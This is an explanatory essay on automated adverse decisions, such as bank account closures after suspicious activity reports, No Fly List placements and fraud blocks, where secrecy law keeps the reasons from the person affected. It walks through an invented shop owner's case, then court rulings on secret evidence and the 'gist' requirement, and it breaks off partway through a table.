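# Automated Decisions Against People Who Cannot Legally Be Told Why

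## How a decision comes to have reasons that cannot be told

An adverse decision takes something away from a person or refuses it, such as a bank account, a seat on a flight, or a benefit payment. Banks and government agencies make these decisions in large numbers, and often use software to pick out the people affected. Usually the person can ask why. But when the decision concerns money laundering or terrorism, secrecy law may stop the bank or agency from answering in full, leaving the person not knowing what they are suspected of.

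Most of this secrecy in the United States comes from money laundering law and national security law, and the United Kingdom and the European Union have similar laws. Money laundering law requires banks to monitor their customers and send the authorities a confidential report when they suspect a crime. Americans call this a suspicious activity report, or SAR; some other countries call it a suspicious transaction report. US banks filed more than 1.8 million SARs in 2022, 50% more than two years earlier, according to the Thomson Reuters figures in *Why banks are suddenly closing down customer accounts* (2023), a New York Times investigation of over 500 closures. In national security, the US government built a terrorist watchlist after the attacks of September 11, 2001. People in this database of known and suspected terrorists typically do not know they are listed.

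### A shop owner loses her account

Joan Mercer, an invented bank customer, owns a convenience store in Ohio and takes much of her money in cash. Her insurer covers no more than $10,000 in the shop's safe, so she deposits about $8,500 at the bank every Monday and Thursday. She has done this for years, and it is legal.

The amounts matter because a US bank must report any customer's cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in one business day. Splitting up cash to keep the bank from filing that report is an offence called structuring. Mercer's deposits look exactly like structuring in the bank's records, because the only difference is her purpose, which the records don't show.

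The alert comes from software, before anyone has looked at Mercer. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners work from, describes typical filters. (FFIEC is the council through which US bank regulators agree on common examination standards, and BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US money laundering statute.) One filter picks out cash deposits between, say, $7,000 and $10,000. Another adds up smaller deposits over 15 days and flags totals of around $30,000. Mercer trips both, since she makes four or five deposits in any 15 days and they come to at least $34,000. Large banks usually also run adaptive systems, which learn from an account's history and compare the customer with a peer group, so whether they flag Mercer depends on which other shops the bank has grouped her with. People choose the thresholds, and FFIEC expects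 a bank's managers to be able to explain them to examiners, though not to customers.

An analyst then reads the account history and the customer file, perhaps searches the internet, and writes up a conclusion with a recommendation. At this point the bank should catch its false positives, the innocent people and lawful transactions that its system has flagged. Monitoring normally produces some of these. FFIEC notes that the sale of a house, an inheritance or a gift can raise a red flag simply because it is unusual for the account. Some banks ring the customer to ask. Kathryn Reimann, a former chief compliance officer of Citibank, wondered how fair it is to close an account on a machine's alert when the bank has made no tailored attempt to find out whether the customer can explain (Reimann (2022), in *AML and UDAAP*, an article for the American Bankers Association's journal). Even customers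 who explain can lose their accounts. *Banks Shut Down Customer Accounts Without Explanation*, a summary of the Times investigation in the accountants' newsletter The Trusted Professional, describes Steven Ferker, who withdrew cash in amounts of $7,000 to $12,000 to pay a building contractor. Citi rang him about the withdrawals repeatedly, he explained each time, and Citi closed his account anyway.

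Nobody calls Mercer, so the insurance limit never gets into her file. The recommendation goes to a person or committee that makes the final decision on whether to file a SAR. The standard is low. A bank must file on transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal activity, that the customer designed them to evade the reporting rules, or that they have no apparent lawful purpose. It does not have to establish that a crime took place, because investigation is the job of law enforcement. FFIEC describes the choice to file as "an inherently subjective judgment". The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, has tried to reduce filings on customers like Mercer. Its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) told banks that deposits near $10,000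 are not enough by themselves, and that the bank needs some reason to suspect evasion. The committee looks at years of deposits between $8,000 and $9,000, decides that it has such a reason, and files.

From then on SAR confidentiality applies. This US rule forbids the bank, its directors and every employee from disclosing a SAR or anything that would reveal that one exists. Unlawfully telling a suspect that someone has reported them or is investigating them is called tipping off. The US rule also forbids a bank from revealing that no SAR exists, so a customer with no report against them cannot get the bank to confirm that.

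Mercer goes on depositing $8,500 twice a week, because nobody has told her that anything is wrong. For many years FinCEN's guidance suggested that banks report continuing activity every 90 days, and banks came to treat this as an obligation until FinCEN corrected them in October 2025. On the timeline in that guidance, a bank that detects suspicious activity on day 0 files its first SAR by day 30 and its second by day 150. The bank's silence helps to produce the second report, because Mercer would have brought in her insurance policy or changed her routine if the bank had warned her. A money launderer would also have changed routine, which is why banks may not warn customers.

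### Closing the account

No US anti-money-laundering rule obliges the bank to close Mercer's account. FinCEN (2021) states that a bank need not end a customer relationship after filing one SAR or any number of them. The police sometimes ask a bank in writing to keep a suspect's account open so that they can watch it, and the bank may agree or refuse.

The bank must have a policy. Examiners check that its procedures cover FFIEC's item on considering closure after continuous suspicious activity, but the bank writes the criteria itself. Some banks set a number of SARs, and Reimann gives automatic closure after two as an example. In *Structuring Customer*, on a forum for bank compliance staff, edAudit and rlcarey (2020) described other limits. One wrote that most banks allow three strikes in a lifetime, and the other had worked under a rule of "one and done". These practitioners' remarks are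 good evidence that counting rules exist, but not of how common they are.

Under a counting rule, a bank can close an account without anyone asking whether closing it makes sense. People signed off on each of Mercer's SARs, and senior people had earlier approved the rule, but filing the second SAR triggers closure. At banks without such a rule, senior management or legal staff usually decide whether to close an account after weighing the relationship as a whole.

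The case for a blanket rule is easy to see from inside a bank. It is cheap, it is consistent, and Reimann thought that rules of this type had probably satisfied examiners and auditors for years. A bank that keeps a launderer risks penalties, and its compliance staff may be personally exposed, while a bank that drops an honest shopkeeper loses a small account. ABI, the American Bankruptcy Institute, quotes the Bank Policy Institute, which represents mid-size and large banks, as saying that "all their incentives are toward closing accounts". Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* suggests that an expectation of closure after repeated SARs may have pushed banks into de-banking lawful cash businesses such as restaurants and convenience stores. (De-banking means a bank's refusal or withdrawal of accounts or services, whatever the reason.)

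FinCEN's 2025 guidance ought to help such businesses, since it should mean fewer SARs on cash deposits. American Banker's 2026 opinion article *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* predicts that ordinary customers will fare worse, with fewer repeat reports but faster account closures once a bank has filed one. The guidance doesn't tell banks to close any accounts, though the article may still be right about how they will behave. As ABI points out, the link between reports and closures is loose. Many SARs never lead to a closure, and many closures happen without a SAR.

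Mercer's letter gives her 30 days and says the account no longer fits the bank's strategy, a phrase that Reimann says banks often use in these cases. She asks at the branch, but the manager does not know the reason and could not look it up, because banks separate their anti-money-laundering staff from other employees to reduce the risk of a leak. Ferker's branch manager told him, "Don't ask me. Ask the computer that flagged you." The call centre does not tell her the reason either. The legal blog post *When Banks Become Cops* (2023) gives the usual script as "we can close your account for any reason at any time". If Mercer complains to head office, she can expect a form letter that repeats the phrase about strategy, like the one the customer in Reimann's worked example got after ten days.

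### Watchlists and fraud blocks

People decide who goes on the terrorist watchlist, and software then checks travellers against it. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate someone, and the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs, accepts or rejects the nomination. The usual test is reasonable suspicion that the person is or has been engaged in terrorism or in helping it, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. People on one part of the watchlist, the No Fly List, may not board aircraft in US airspace, and to be put on it they must also meet a test of threat, for instance to an aircraft or to the homeland. After a man tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, officials moved a batch of names onto the No Fly List, including people with no recorded personal involvement in terrorism, and took more than two years to finish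 reviewing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List*. When someone books a flight, a government system compares their name, date of birth and gender with the lists, and staff review the possible matches by hand. A false positive can therefore arise because an official listed the wrong person or because the computer matched an innocent traveller to a stranger with a similar name, and in both cases the traveller sees the same thing, a boarding pass that will not print.

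A fraud block is faster and more fully automatic. Software scores a card payment or transfer before the money moves, using such things as the amount, the payee, the device and the customer's past habits, and declines or holds the payment if the score passes a threshold. No person is involved until the customer complains or the held payment reaches an analyst. Benefits agencies similarly check claims against other records and hold the money where details clash, usually until a caseworker has looked. The customer or claimant finds out quickly because the payment fails to arrive. In the United States, a bank can usually tell the customer that it suspected fraud. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) lists this message among those that would not typically reveal a SAR. Banks and agencies are much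 less willing to name the signal that triggered the block, since a fraudster could use the answer to get past it next time.

### Four causes of silence

From the outside these silences look alike. They have four different causes.

- A statute forbids disclosure. SAR confidentiality is the main example, and a bank that wanted to tell Mercer about her SAR would break the law by doing so. The ban has edges, however. It protects the report and anything that would reveal the report, and leaves the bank free to discuss the underlying transactions, as FinCEN and the bank regulators restated in September 2026.
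- The information is classified or privileged. The watchlist itself is sensitive but unclassified, while the intelligence behind an international terrorism entry sits in a classified database. In court the government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a case on national security grounds. An official who holds the material may not pass it on. The government as a whole has more room than a bank does, because it can declassify a document or write an unclassified summary of it.
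- A duty to give reasons has an exception. Under the US Freedom of Information Act a person has a right to federal records, subject to exemptions, and an agency may reply to a watchlist request that it can neither confirm nor deny having any. European data protection law has a similar shape, with rights to information and exceptions for matters such as crime prevention. An exception lifts the duty to answer. It does not by itself make answering unlawful.
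- The decision-maker prefers to say nothing. The bank may fear a lawsuit, or an argument with the customer, or an employee who says too much and strays into what the statute does forbid. Saying nothing is also cheaper.

Only a statutory ban or classified or privileged information forbids an explanation. An exception or a preference leaves the decision-maker free to give one.

The same letter can have several causes. In Mercer's case, the statute forbids the bank to tell her that it filed two SARs. It does not forbid the bank to tell her that her frequent cash deposits just under $10,000 worried its staff, which is the explanation she needs. The bank chose to leave that out. Mercer cannot know this, because the bank would send the same letter if it had filed no SAR.

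According to GAO, the government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is on a watchlist. Officials say disclosure could expose sources and methods and let suspects change their behaviour or destroy evidence. Here, too, the secrecy has more than one cause, since the intelligence is classified and officials also adopted a policy of never confirming a name. They have since relaxed that policy for some people on the No Fly List, after a court ruled against the government.

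### What it takes to contest a decision

Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reversed if it is wrong. Its core in US constitutional law is notice and a chance to be heard by a neutral party. To contest a decision, a person normally needs notice of it, reasons specific enough to answer, access to the evidence, a reviewer independent of whoever decided, and a remedy that undoes the damage. Secrecy undermines different requirements in the three settings.

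| | Account closed after a SAR | Name on the US watchlist | Payment blocked for suspected fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The customer learns of the closure, never of the SAR | None on listing; citizens and permanent residents whom the No Fly List keeps off a flight can later ask | Usually survives, because the payment fails |
| Reasons | The statute removes the SAR; the bank often withholds the rest by preference | Mostly gone; some people on the No Fly List can get an unclassified summary | No general ban; the payer often withholds detail by preference or under an exception |
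| Evidence | The customer has their own statements; the bank must refuse to produce the SAR, even under a subpoena | Gone where classified | The payer usually keeps the score and signals to itself |
| Independent reviewer | Nobody outside the bank need approve the closure; a regulator can take a complaint | Officials and judges can review, on evidence the traveller may not see | Varies; benefits systems commonly allow an appeal |
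| Remedy | The bank may reopen the account; the law bars suits over the report itself | Removal or correction, which the government may not confirm | The payer releases the money |

A bank customer's remedy is weaker than it looks. Federal law protects a bank from civil liability for sending a report to the authorities and for not telling the customer about it. That protection does not cover closing the account, but the account agreement usually lets the bank do that at will, which leaves Mercer little to sue over.

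Travellers who believe that the government has wrongly listed or stopped them can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). Staff with access to the file review it again and can take a name off the list. But the traveller still has to guess at the accusation, and may send proof of innocence on the wrong point.

The harm from losing the reasons therefore appears further down the table. Mercer can still write to a regulator, and a sympathetic reviewer at the bank could quickly restore her account. The insurance policy that would clear her is in a drawer under the till, but she has no reason to think it matters.

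### Where the disagreement lies

There are four main views on keeping the reasons for a decision secret. Defenders of the present arrangements hold that secrecy is acceptable if officials or judges who can see the whole file review the decision. Their strongest opponents hold that a person must always learn the essence of the case, meaning a summary of the grounds that omits sources and methods but is specific enough to answer. Others focus on the automation and argue that people singled out by software should, with some exceptions, get an explanation of how it reached its result. A fourth group argues that governments and banks keep far too many reasons secret and should keep fewer.

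These views depend on four disputed questions: how much the law requires banks to keep secret, how often the decisions are wrong, whether someone else can contest a decision on the person's behalf, and whether an institution can correct its errors without giving reasons.

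## The case for secrecy with official review

Police forces, the US government and financial intelligence units (agencies such as FinCEN that receive reports of suspicious transactions) defend the present arrangements by arguing that telling suspects the reasons for a decision does irreversible damage. They also argue that a person can get a fair decision without hearing the reasons, provided that officials and judges with access to the file review the decision. There is good evidence of the damage. It is harder to say whether the review is good enough, and the best recent test is a No Fly List case that a US appeals court decided in April 2026.

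### What a warning does

In June 2018 an investigator from the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), a British agency that prosecutes major fraud, telephoned a solicitor named William Osmond. The SFO suspected money laundering in £4 million that one of Osmond's clients had lent towards a property in Mayfair. Osmond rang the client the next day, and six days later he flew to Malta, where the client lived, to discuss the investigation. He worked out his answers to the SFO with the client, and he sent investigators a letter of engagement that he had forged and backdated to 2013. A jury convicted him of tipping off and forgery, and the Court of Appeal refused him permission to appeal in *R v William Osmond* (2026).

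After that phone call, the SFO could no longer get the independent recollection it had wanted from one man. The judges thought telling the target about an investigation was "inherently likely to prejudice" it, because the target may destroy evidence or try to evade justice. A bank customer who learned of a SAR could act faster than Osmond's client did and empty the account the same afternoon. A rule that let the bank warn only innocent customers such as Joan Mercer would not work, because the bank files a report when it does not know whether a customer is innocent.

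Giving customers reasons would also help launderers. If a bank told Mercer exactly which deposits its software picks out, she would have no use for the information, but a launderer with accounts at six banks could ask each of them the same question and work out the thresholds. This argument has limits, since the FFIEC manual publishes typical filters and only each bank's own settings are worth keeping secret. It does explain why a bank may not tell a customer that no SAR exists. If banks could tell customers this when it was true, a refusal would reveal to other customers that a report had been filed.

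Secrecy also protects the people who supply the information. A reason detailed enough for someone to contest often reveals its source, who may be an informant in a small group or a cashier who remembers what a customer asked about reporting limits. If customers could work out who had reported them, fewer people would make reports.

Defenders of secrecy see the harm to the person as limited. A SAR is not a charge, and FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) allows government officials to disclose one only to fulfil their official duties. A customer who loses an account can apply to another bank, and a traveller who cannot fly can go by land or sea. But the harm depends on the person, and the point about travel looks much weaker for someone whose family lives on another continent.

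### The two prohibitions

In the United States the ban on telling the customer is in section 5318(g)(2) of title 31 of the US Code. The wording in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013) also binds staff who have since left the bank, and a parallel clause binds government officials. The ban on notifying applies whether or not the disclosure would do any harm. (How far it reaches beyond the report itself is a separate dispute.)

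In Britain, section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* creates two offences for people in regulated businesses, such as banks and solicitors who handle property deals. One is revealing that somebody has made a report to the authorities. The other, which Osmond committed, is revealing that a money laundering investigation is under way or being considered. For both offences, the prosecution must show that the disclosure was likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

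Osmond's barrister argued that the SFO had suffered no prejudice, because nobody had shown that the answers or documents would have been different without the client's help. The Court of Appeal held that this was no defence, because the offence depends on how likely the harm was at the moment of disclosure. A defendant is not guilty of this offence if he neither knew nor suspected that harm was likely.

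On paper, a British bank has some room to warn a customer when the warning could not hurt any investigation, while an American bank has none. The practical difference is probably small, because a bank rarely knows what the police are working on and an employee who guesses wrong may face prosecution.

Neither section gives the customer any review in exchange for the silence. Defenders can answer that a report by itself takes nothing from the customer, and that the bank makes its own decision to close an account. That may be fair to the legislators, but then the defenders' second claim, that officials check the file on the person's behalf, hardly applies to someone in Mercer's position. That claim has to depend on the No Fly List, where the government itself takes something away and has built a procedure for people who object.

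### How a traveller objects

The ruling that made officials relax their neither-confirm-nor-deny policy came from a federal judge in Oregon, and the government revised DHS TRIP in 2015 as a result. The present procedure for citizens and permanent residents, as judges describe it in the D.C. Circuit's *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026) and in a companion case of the same day, runs as follows. (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington, and the Transportation Security Administration, or TSA, is the agency that screens air passengers and runs DHS TRIP.)

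1. The Threat Screening Center checks whether the traveller is on the No Fly List at all. About 98% of complaints to DHS TRIP end at this matching stage, because the traveller turns out not to be anyone on the watchlist.
2. TSA tells the traveller by letter whether they are on the No Fly List, and offers a listed traveller more information.
3. If the traveller asks for it, TSA and the Center prepare an unclassified summary of the evidence, and the traveller may reply.
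4. The Center reads the reply. It either takes the traveller off the list or recommends that the head of TSA, the Administrator, keep them on it.
5. The Administrator issues a final order that keeps the traveller on the list, removes them, or sends the case back to the Center with questions.
6. The traveller can ask a federal appeals court to set the order aside.

The defenders' strongest figure is that about 98% of people who complain are not on the list. Staff can establish this by comparing identities, without disclosing any intelligence. Secrecy matters for the remaining 2% or so, because they are the people the government did intend to list.

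### What Khalid learned

Saad bin Khalid is a US citizen of Pakistani descent who moved between the two countries as a child. By his account, officials first put him through extra screening in 2012, when he was 16 or 17 and flying from Pakistan to the United States. FBI agents then questioned him about his activities and contacts in Pakistan. In 2019 he could not board a flight on the same route. He complained to DHS TRIP, learned that he was on the No Fly List, and sued while waiting to hear why. The government let him fly to the United States once, in March 2022, and he left in May. His wife and children had stayed in Pakistan.

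The unclassified summary came in January 2022 and put him under the No Fly criterion for people who threaten to carry out a violent act of terrorism and have the capability to do so. The government said it still had concerns about his "association with a known terrorist organization" and about his "candor" when the FBI asked him in 2012 about his contacts and activities in Pakistan since 2008. He was 12 or 13 in 2008. The passages that the judges quote do not name the organisation or specify which of his answers the agents disbelieved.

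Khalid's lawyer replied that Khalid had been a minor at the time of the interview and had told the truth as best he remembered it. The lawyer also said that Khalid had no association with foreign terrorists, no wish to harm the United States and no capability to do it. These are denials, and it is hard to see what else he could have sent. The judges mention another traveller, Tarhuni, whom the government told it was concerned about a trip to Libya in 2011 and 2012. Because he knew which trip was at issue, he could reply with a detailed account of what he had done there. The government took him off the list.

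In June 2022 the Administrator decided that Khalid belonged on the list, and told him that TSA was withholding further information to protect national security and law enforcement work. When the case reached the D.C. Circuit, TSA put a redacted record on the public docket and gave the rest to the judges alone. Khalid asked to see the rest, and the court refused.

The sealed part contained three kinds of material: FBI and border agency information that the government said was privileged, details of passenger screening that TSA regulations keep from the public, and classified intelligence. Officials submitted sworn declarations on the privileged and screening material, explaining why it had to stay secret and what they had tried to release. They offered nothing specific about the classified intelligence. The judges read that intelligence and decided for themselves that the government had classified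 it properly.

Under D.C. Circuit precedent, judges may rely on evidence that one side cannot see "only in the most extraordinary circumstances". The government must properly invoke a privilege, show a compelling security concern, and first make public as much as it safely can. The judges found that TSA had met these conditions.

### The balance in Mathews v. Eldridge

Khalid's main constitutional argument was that the government had denied him due process, the fair procedure it owes to people before or after it takes something from them. The test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. A court weighs three things:

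- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, together with the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards.

Judges do not usually write this as arithmetic, but doing so makes the logic easier to follow. Let $V$ be what the person stands to lose, $\Delta p$ the amount by which an extra safeguard would cut the chance of losing it wrongly, and $C$ the cost of the safeguard to the government. The person should get the safeguard if

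$$\Delta p \times V > C$$

If the safeguard could not change the result, $\Delta p$ is zero, and the person loses no matter how much is at stake. The person also loses if $C$ has no upper limit, however likely the mistake is.

In Khalid's case the judges took most of these quantities from an earlier D.C. Circuit decision, *Julienne Eden Busic v. Transportation Security Administration* (2023). In 1976 Busic and several others hijacked an airliner and forced it to fly to Paris. The bombs on board were fake, but the group had left a real one in New York's Grand Central Station, and it killed a police officer. Busic spent thirteen years in prison and then flew without trouble for two decades, until a gate agent turned her away in 2009. She argued that one act nearly fifty years earlier did not make her a threat today. The court rejected this in a four-page judgment, which it first issued as unpublished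 and later published at TSA's request.

| Term of the balance | Busic (2023) | Khalid (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest | She has a right to travel, but no fundamental right to do it by plane | Significant, but he can travel by other means; harm to his reputation adds nothing unless he also lost a recognised legal right |
| Risk of error and value of further safeguards | Any substitute safeguards would be "impracticable" given what is at stake | No fresh estimate; the judges followed Busic, in which the court had upheld the procedure |
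| Government's interest | National security, an interest "of the highest order" | The same, quoting Busic |

The reliance on Busic looks weakest in the middle row. Busic admitted the hijacking but disagreed with TSA about what it implied. Seeing more of the file would probably not have helped her much, so her $\Delta p$ was close to zero. Khalid, however, disputes the facts. If he has no association with a terrorist organisation, learning which organisation the government has in mind might let him prove it. The value of a safeguard could therefore be high for him, but the 2026 opinion contains no separate estimate of it.

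The reasoning the judges borrowed also has a gap. To show that more procedure would not help, the Busic panel relied on the Administrator's statement that alternatives to the No Fly List "cannot be 100 percent effective". That is a reason to keep the list, but it does not bear on whether TSA could give travellers a fuller summary or let a security-cleared lawyer argue against the sealed evidence. And if the government need not accept any added risk, $C$ is in effect unlimited and no traveller can win.

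In fairness to the 2026 panel, one panel of the court is ordinarily bound by another's published decision, and the only new factor the opinion describes Khalid adding to the balance was his reputation. His other arguments also failed. The judges dismissed his religious freedom claim, about a future pilgrimage to Mecca, because he had no concrete plans to travel there through US airspace. They also held that Congress had clearly authorised TSA to keep people off planes.

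### What the judges could check

The government's answer is that the court itself reviewed the evidence Khalid could not see. All three judges read the sealed record and agreed that the Administrator had adequate justification. Khalid suspected that the government had listed him for being a young Muslim man with Pakistani roots, but the judges wrote that the record confirmed TSA had relied on relevant and permissible factors. Judge Pillard, who wrote the opinion, did not defer to the government automatically. She dissented in Khalid's favour in the companion case the same day, and she would very likely have noticed if the sealed file had been empty.

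Defenders can also point out that the government can take someone off a list at any time but cannot make an exposed informant anonymous again. Even so, removal would not give Khalid back the years since 2019.

The judges applied a modest standard, however. The Congressional Research Service explains that reasonable suspicion is enough for the extra No Fly criteria too. The court then asks whether the Administrator had evidence that a reasonable person might accept, and it is "highly deferential" in security cases. The Administrator had closely followed the Center's recommendation, and the judges thought it reasonable for him to trust the Center's analysis. A doubtful item in the file can therefore stand as long as each reviewer finds someone else's view of it reasonable.

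Review of this kind can catch a file that contradicts itself. The judges cite a precedent under which a decision is invalid if the agency's own record flatly contradicts its factual premise. Review is much worse at catching a file that is consistent but false, because that takes someone who knows what is missing. Khalid guessed that the case against him probably rested on unreliable statements from his estranged mother, which the court neither confirmed nor rejected. If he is right, he is the person best placed to explain why she might have lied, but the judges had only his guess to set against whatever the file contained. If he is right, the case also shows why the government keeps such statements secret, since a summary detailed enough for him to answer would have told him who had informed on him.

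The public cannot judge how close the case was, because the judges state their conclusion about the sealed evidence in a few sentences and cannot reveal its content.

### Which file the judges saw

Khalid also challenged his place on the wider terrorist watchlist, which held over a million names in 2024. Being on it brings searches at the border, and he alleged that it had also delayed his wife's visa. This claim went to a district court because the Center runs the watchlist, and district courts hear complaints about the Center, while only an appeals court can set aside a TSA order. The district judge dismissed the claim, and Khalid appealed.

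In *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche* (2026), two of the same three D.C. Circuit judges accepted that Khalid's injuries were real but ruled against him. The No Fly List is part of the watchlist, so a district judge who took him off the watchlist would also take him off the No Fly List, in effect canceling the TSA order that the appeals court had just upheld. The majority therefore held that he can sue over the watchlist only after he gets off the No Fly List.

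Pillard thought this was backwards. The Center makes every listing decision and can overturn a TSA order at any time by removing the person, so she saw no reason why a district judge could not order it to remove someone. She pointed out that on the majority's reading, neither court could review Khalid's claim that the Center had wrongly put him on the watchlist.

Pillard's dissent also implies that the sealed record may have left out relevant evidence. In the No Fly case, the judges read the record that was before TSA, and Pillard found nothing to show that the Center routinely gives TSA its whole file. As she describes it, TSA mostly works from what the traveller submits and what the Center passes along, and the rest of the Center's evidence might undermine the inferences that the Administrator drew. The majority understood the procedure to mean that the Administrator reviews the entire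 file and must also be satisfied that the person meets the watchlist standard. They conceded that no document states this outright but said that the record as a whole implies it.

If Pillard is right, the defenders' claim that judges can check the file needs qualifying, because the judges in Khalid's case may have seen only what the accusing agency selected. Papers, Please!'s *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on “no-fly” list* (2026), a post on a site that campaigns for the freedom to travel, goes further and treats it as settled that neither TSA nor the court saw some of the evidence. The dissent establishes only that the government never showed otherwise, but that is still a problem for a system whose fairness depends on somebody having seen everything.

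Khalid still has some options. If officials stop or delay him again, he can go back to DHS TRIP, and the Center must review his case afresh. He could then ask the appeals court to review any new order, which it would do under the same deferential standard. The Center also reviews every American on the watchlist biannually, and each new decision replaces the last. All three judges agreed that he could bring a new suit against the Center in district court over a decision that has replaced the 2022 order, so long as he does not start another DHS TRIP complaint. Pillard thought he could do so immediately, and over both lists. As a result, a listed traveller in Washington's circuit may now, oddly, do better by not returning to the government's complaints procedure once it has turned him down.

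People who are no longer on the No Fly List face fewer legal complications. In *Saadiq Long v. Pamela Bondi* (2025), the government had taken a truck driver off that list during his lawsuit. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, let him keep challenging his place on the watchlist because he alleged that it had led TSA to deny him credentials for his work. Papers, Please! would rather Congress passed the Freedom to Travel Act, which would establish a right to travel in federal law and remove challenges to TSA orders from the special review statute.

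A suit against the Center would at least bring the Center's own decision before a judge. The government could invoke the same privileges there, so the judge might see more of the file without Khalid seeing any more of it.

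## The case that a person must always be told the essence

Three judges read the sealed file on Khalid, but he never learned which organisation the government had in mind. Opponents of this kind of secrecy argue that careful reading by judges cannot make up for that, because nobody can answer an accusation they do not know. They think the government may withhold its evidence and sources, but must always tell the person the essence of the case, which lawyers also call the gist, however grave the threat.

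This is a different kind of rule from the balance in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, where a high enough cost to the government, $C$, defeats any safeguard. On the essence view there is a minimum that $C$ cannot touch. If $d$ is how much the government tells the person, and $d_{\min}$ is the least that would let them give a specific answer, the decision may stand only if

$$d \ge d_{\min}$$

whatever the value of $C$. Judges go on balancing everything above the minimum. The government also has a way out, because nobody forces it to reveal anything. It can keep the secret and give up the decision, or give up the evidence behind it.

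European judges developed this rule between 2009 and 2013 in cases about terrorism suspects. They have since refused to apply it in some other settings. American judges came closest to it in 2014, but allowed an exception.

### The detainees' case

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Parliament let the British government detain foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. The government held some of them in high-security prisons for more than three years without trial. Detainees could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a court that read the whole file, but they saw only the open part. A special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer acting in the detainee's interests, saw the rest, and from then on could not speak to the detainee without SIAC's permission.

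Eleven detainees complained to Strasbourg, and the result was the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* of February 2009. The judges conceded a good deal to the government. They accepted that al-Qaeda had created a public emergency, that the state had a strong interest in protecting its sources, and that nothing they had seen suggested SIAC had kept too much secret. They held all the same that a special advocate could do nothing useful for a detainee who knew too little to give instructions. They then went through what nine of the men had known. (The other two had left the country early.)

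| Detainees | What they knew | What they did not know | Enough to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Purchases of particular telecommunications equipment, documents linked to named suspects, meetings with dates and places | The closed evidence | Yes |
| Two | That they had raised money for groups linked to al-Qaeda; one had seen evidence of large sums in his bank account, the other evidence of fraud | The evidence that tied the money to terrorism | No |
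| Two | That they belonged to named extremist groups | Most of what SIAC relied on | No |

The two men accused of fund-raising received plenty of detail. One could have gone through his bank statements line by line, but the accusation was that the money went to terrorists, and he was told nothing on that point that he could dispute. The amount of material a person receives is therefore a poor guide to whether they have been told the gist.

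If the open allegations are only general, the government may not base a detention "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed evidence. It must disclose more, find other evidence, or lose the case.

### Control orders

By 2009 Britain had stopped detaining these suspects and was using control orders, which restricted where people could go and at their most severe came close to house arrest. The government had put 38 people under them, and seven had absconded. Three of the others, known as AF, AN and AE, took their cases to the country's highest court, which was then a committee of the House of Lords. The resulting judgment, *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), is usually called *AF (No 3)*.

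AF, a British and Libyan national, knew that the government alleged he had links with Islamist extremists. He showed that his links with the people it named were innocent. Both sides agreed that the open material gave no reasonable grounds for suspicion, so the whole case against him was in the closed file. AN, a British citizen, knew of general allegations about planning attacks and helping extremists abroad. AE, an Iraqi, knew that the government alleged he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had trained as a terrorist before coming to Britain.

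In an earlier round of this litigation, in 2007, most of the judges thought that such hearings could sometimes be fair. A judge might read the closed evidence and feel sure that nothing the person could say would make a difference. Lord Justice Sedley, dissenting in the court below, thought it "seductively easy" to feel that way after hearing only one side. He wrote that most barristers have watched apparently cast-iron evidence fall apart after ten minutes of well-informed questions.

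Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion in 2009, was only half persuaded by this. The government needed no more than reasonable suspicion, and he thought that closed evidence must sometimes be strong enough to put that beyond dispute. He supported the rule anyway, for three reasons:

- The same low standard lets suspicion rest on a misunderstanding that the person could clear up, and even an able judge cannot reliably tell such a case from an overwhelming one.
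- People resent restrictions that nobody has explained to them, and so do their families and friends.
- The public should be able to see justice done instead of taking it on trust.

All nine judges allowed the appeals, because Strasbourg had decided the point four months earlier. Lord Hoffmann agreed "with very considerable regret". He thought that evidence that looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is, and that the collapsing cases lawyers describe are rare. He also thought that a system that let a thousand guilty people go for fear of convicting one innocent person might not protect the public. "The figures matter", he wrote, but neither he nor his colleagues had any for control orders. His dispute with Sedley is partly about how often seemingly irrefutable evidence turns out to be wrong, which nobody had measured.

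The judges also ruled that a court cannot make the minister disclose the gist. The minister must either disclose it or stop relying on the material, and if the order cannot stand without the material, the judge quashes it. Baroness Hale added that a government unable to tolerate this could consider formally suspending the right to a fair hearing, a step it would have to defend in public.

In AF's and AE's cases, the Home Secretary revoked the orders rather than reveal the secrets. In the High Court's 2010 follow-up judgment, *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*, Mr Justice Silber, who had upheld AE's order two years before, quashed both orders from the date they were made. Hoffmann had warned that the ruling might destroy the control order system. Parliament did replace control orders with a milder measure in 2011, but British courts still hear closed evidence about terrorism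 suspects. The government lost some orders that it wanted because of the rule, but it could go on using secret evidence in the others.

### A gist that a person can answer

The allegation against AE shows how little a serious-sounding accusation can contain. The Strasbourg judges' example of a sufficient allegation was that a man had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. To compare the two, suppose that an informant told the security service that AE spent April and May 2001 at a camp outside a particular town, and that the informant had trained there too. The government could describe this to AE in at least three ways.

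| What AE hears | What he can say in reply | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
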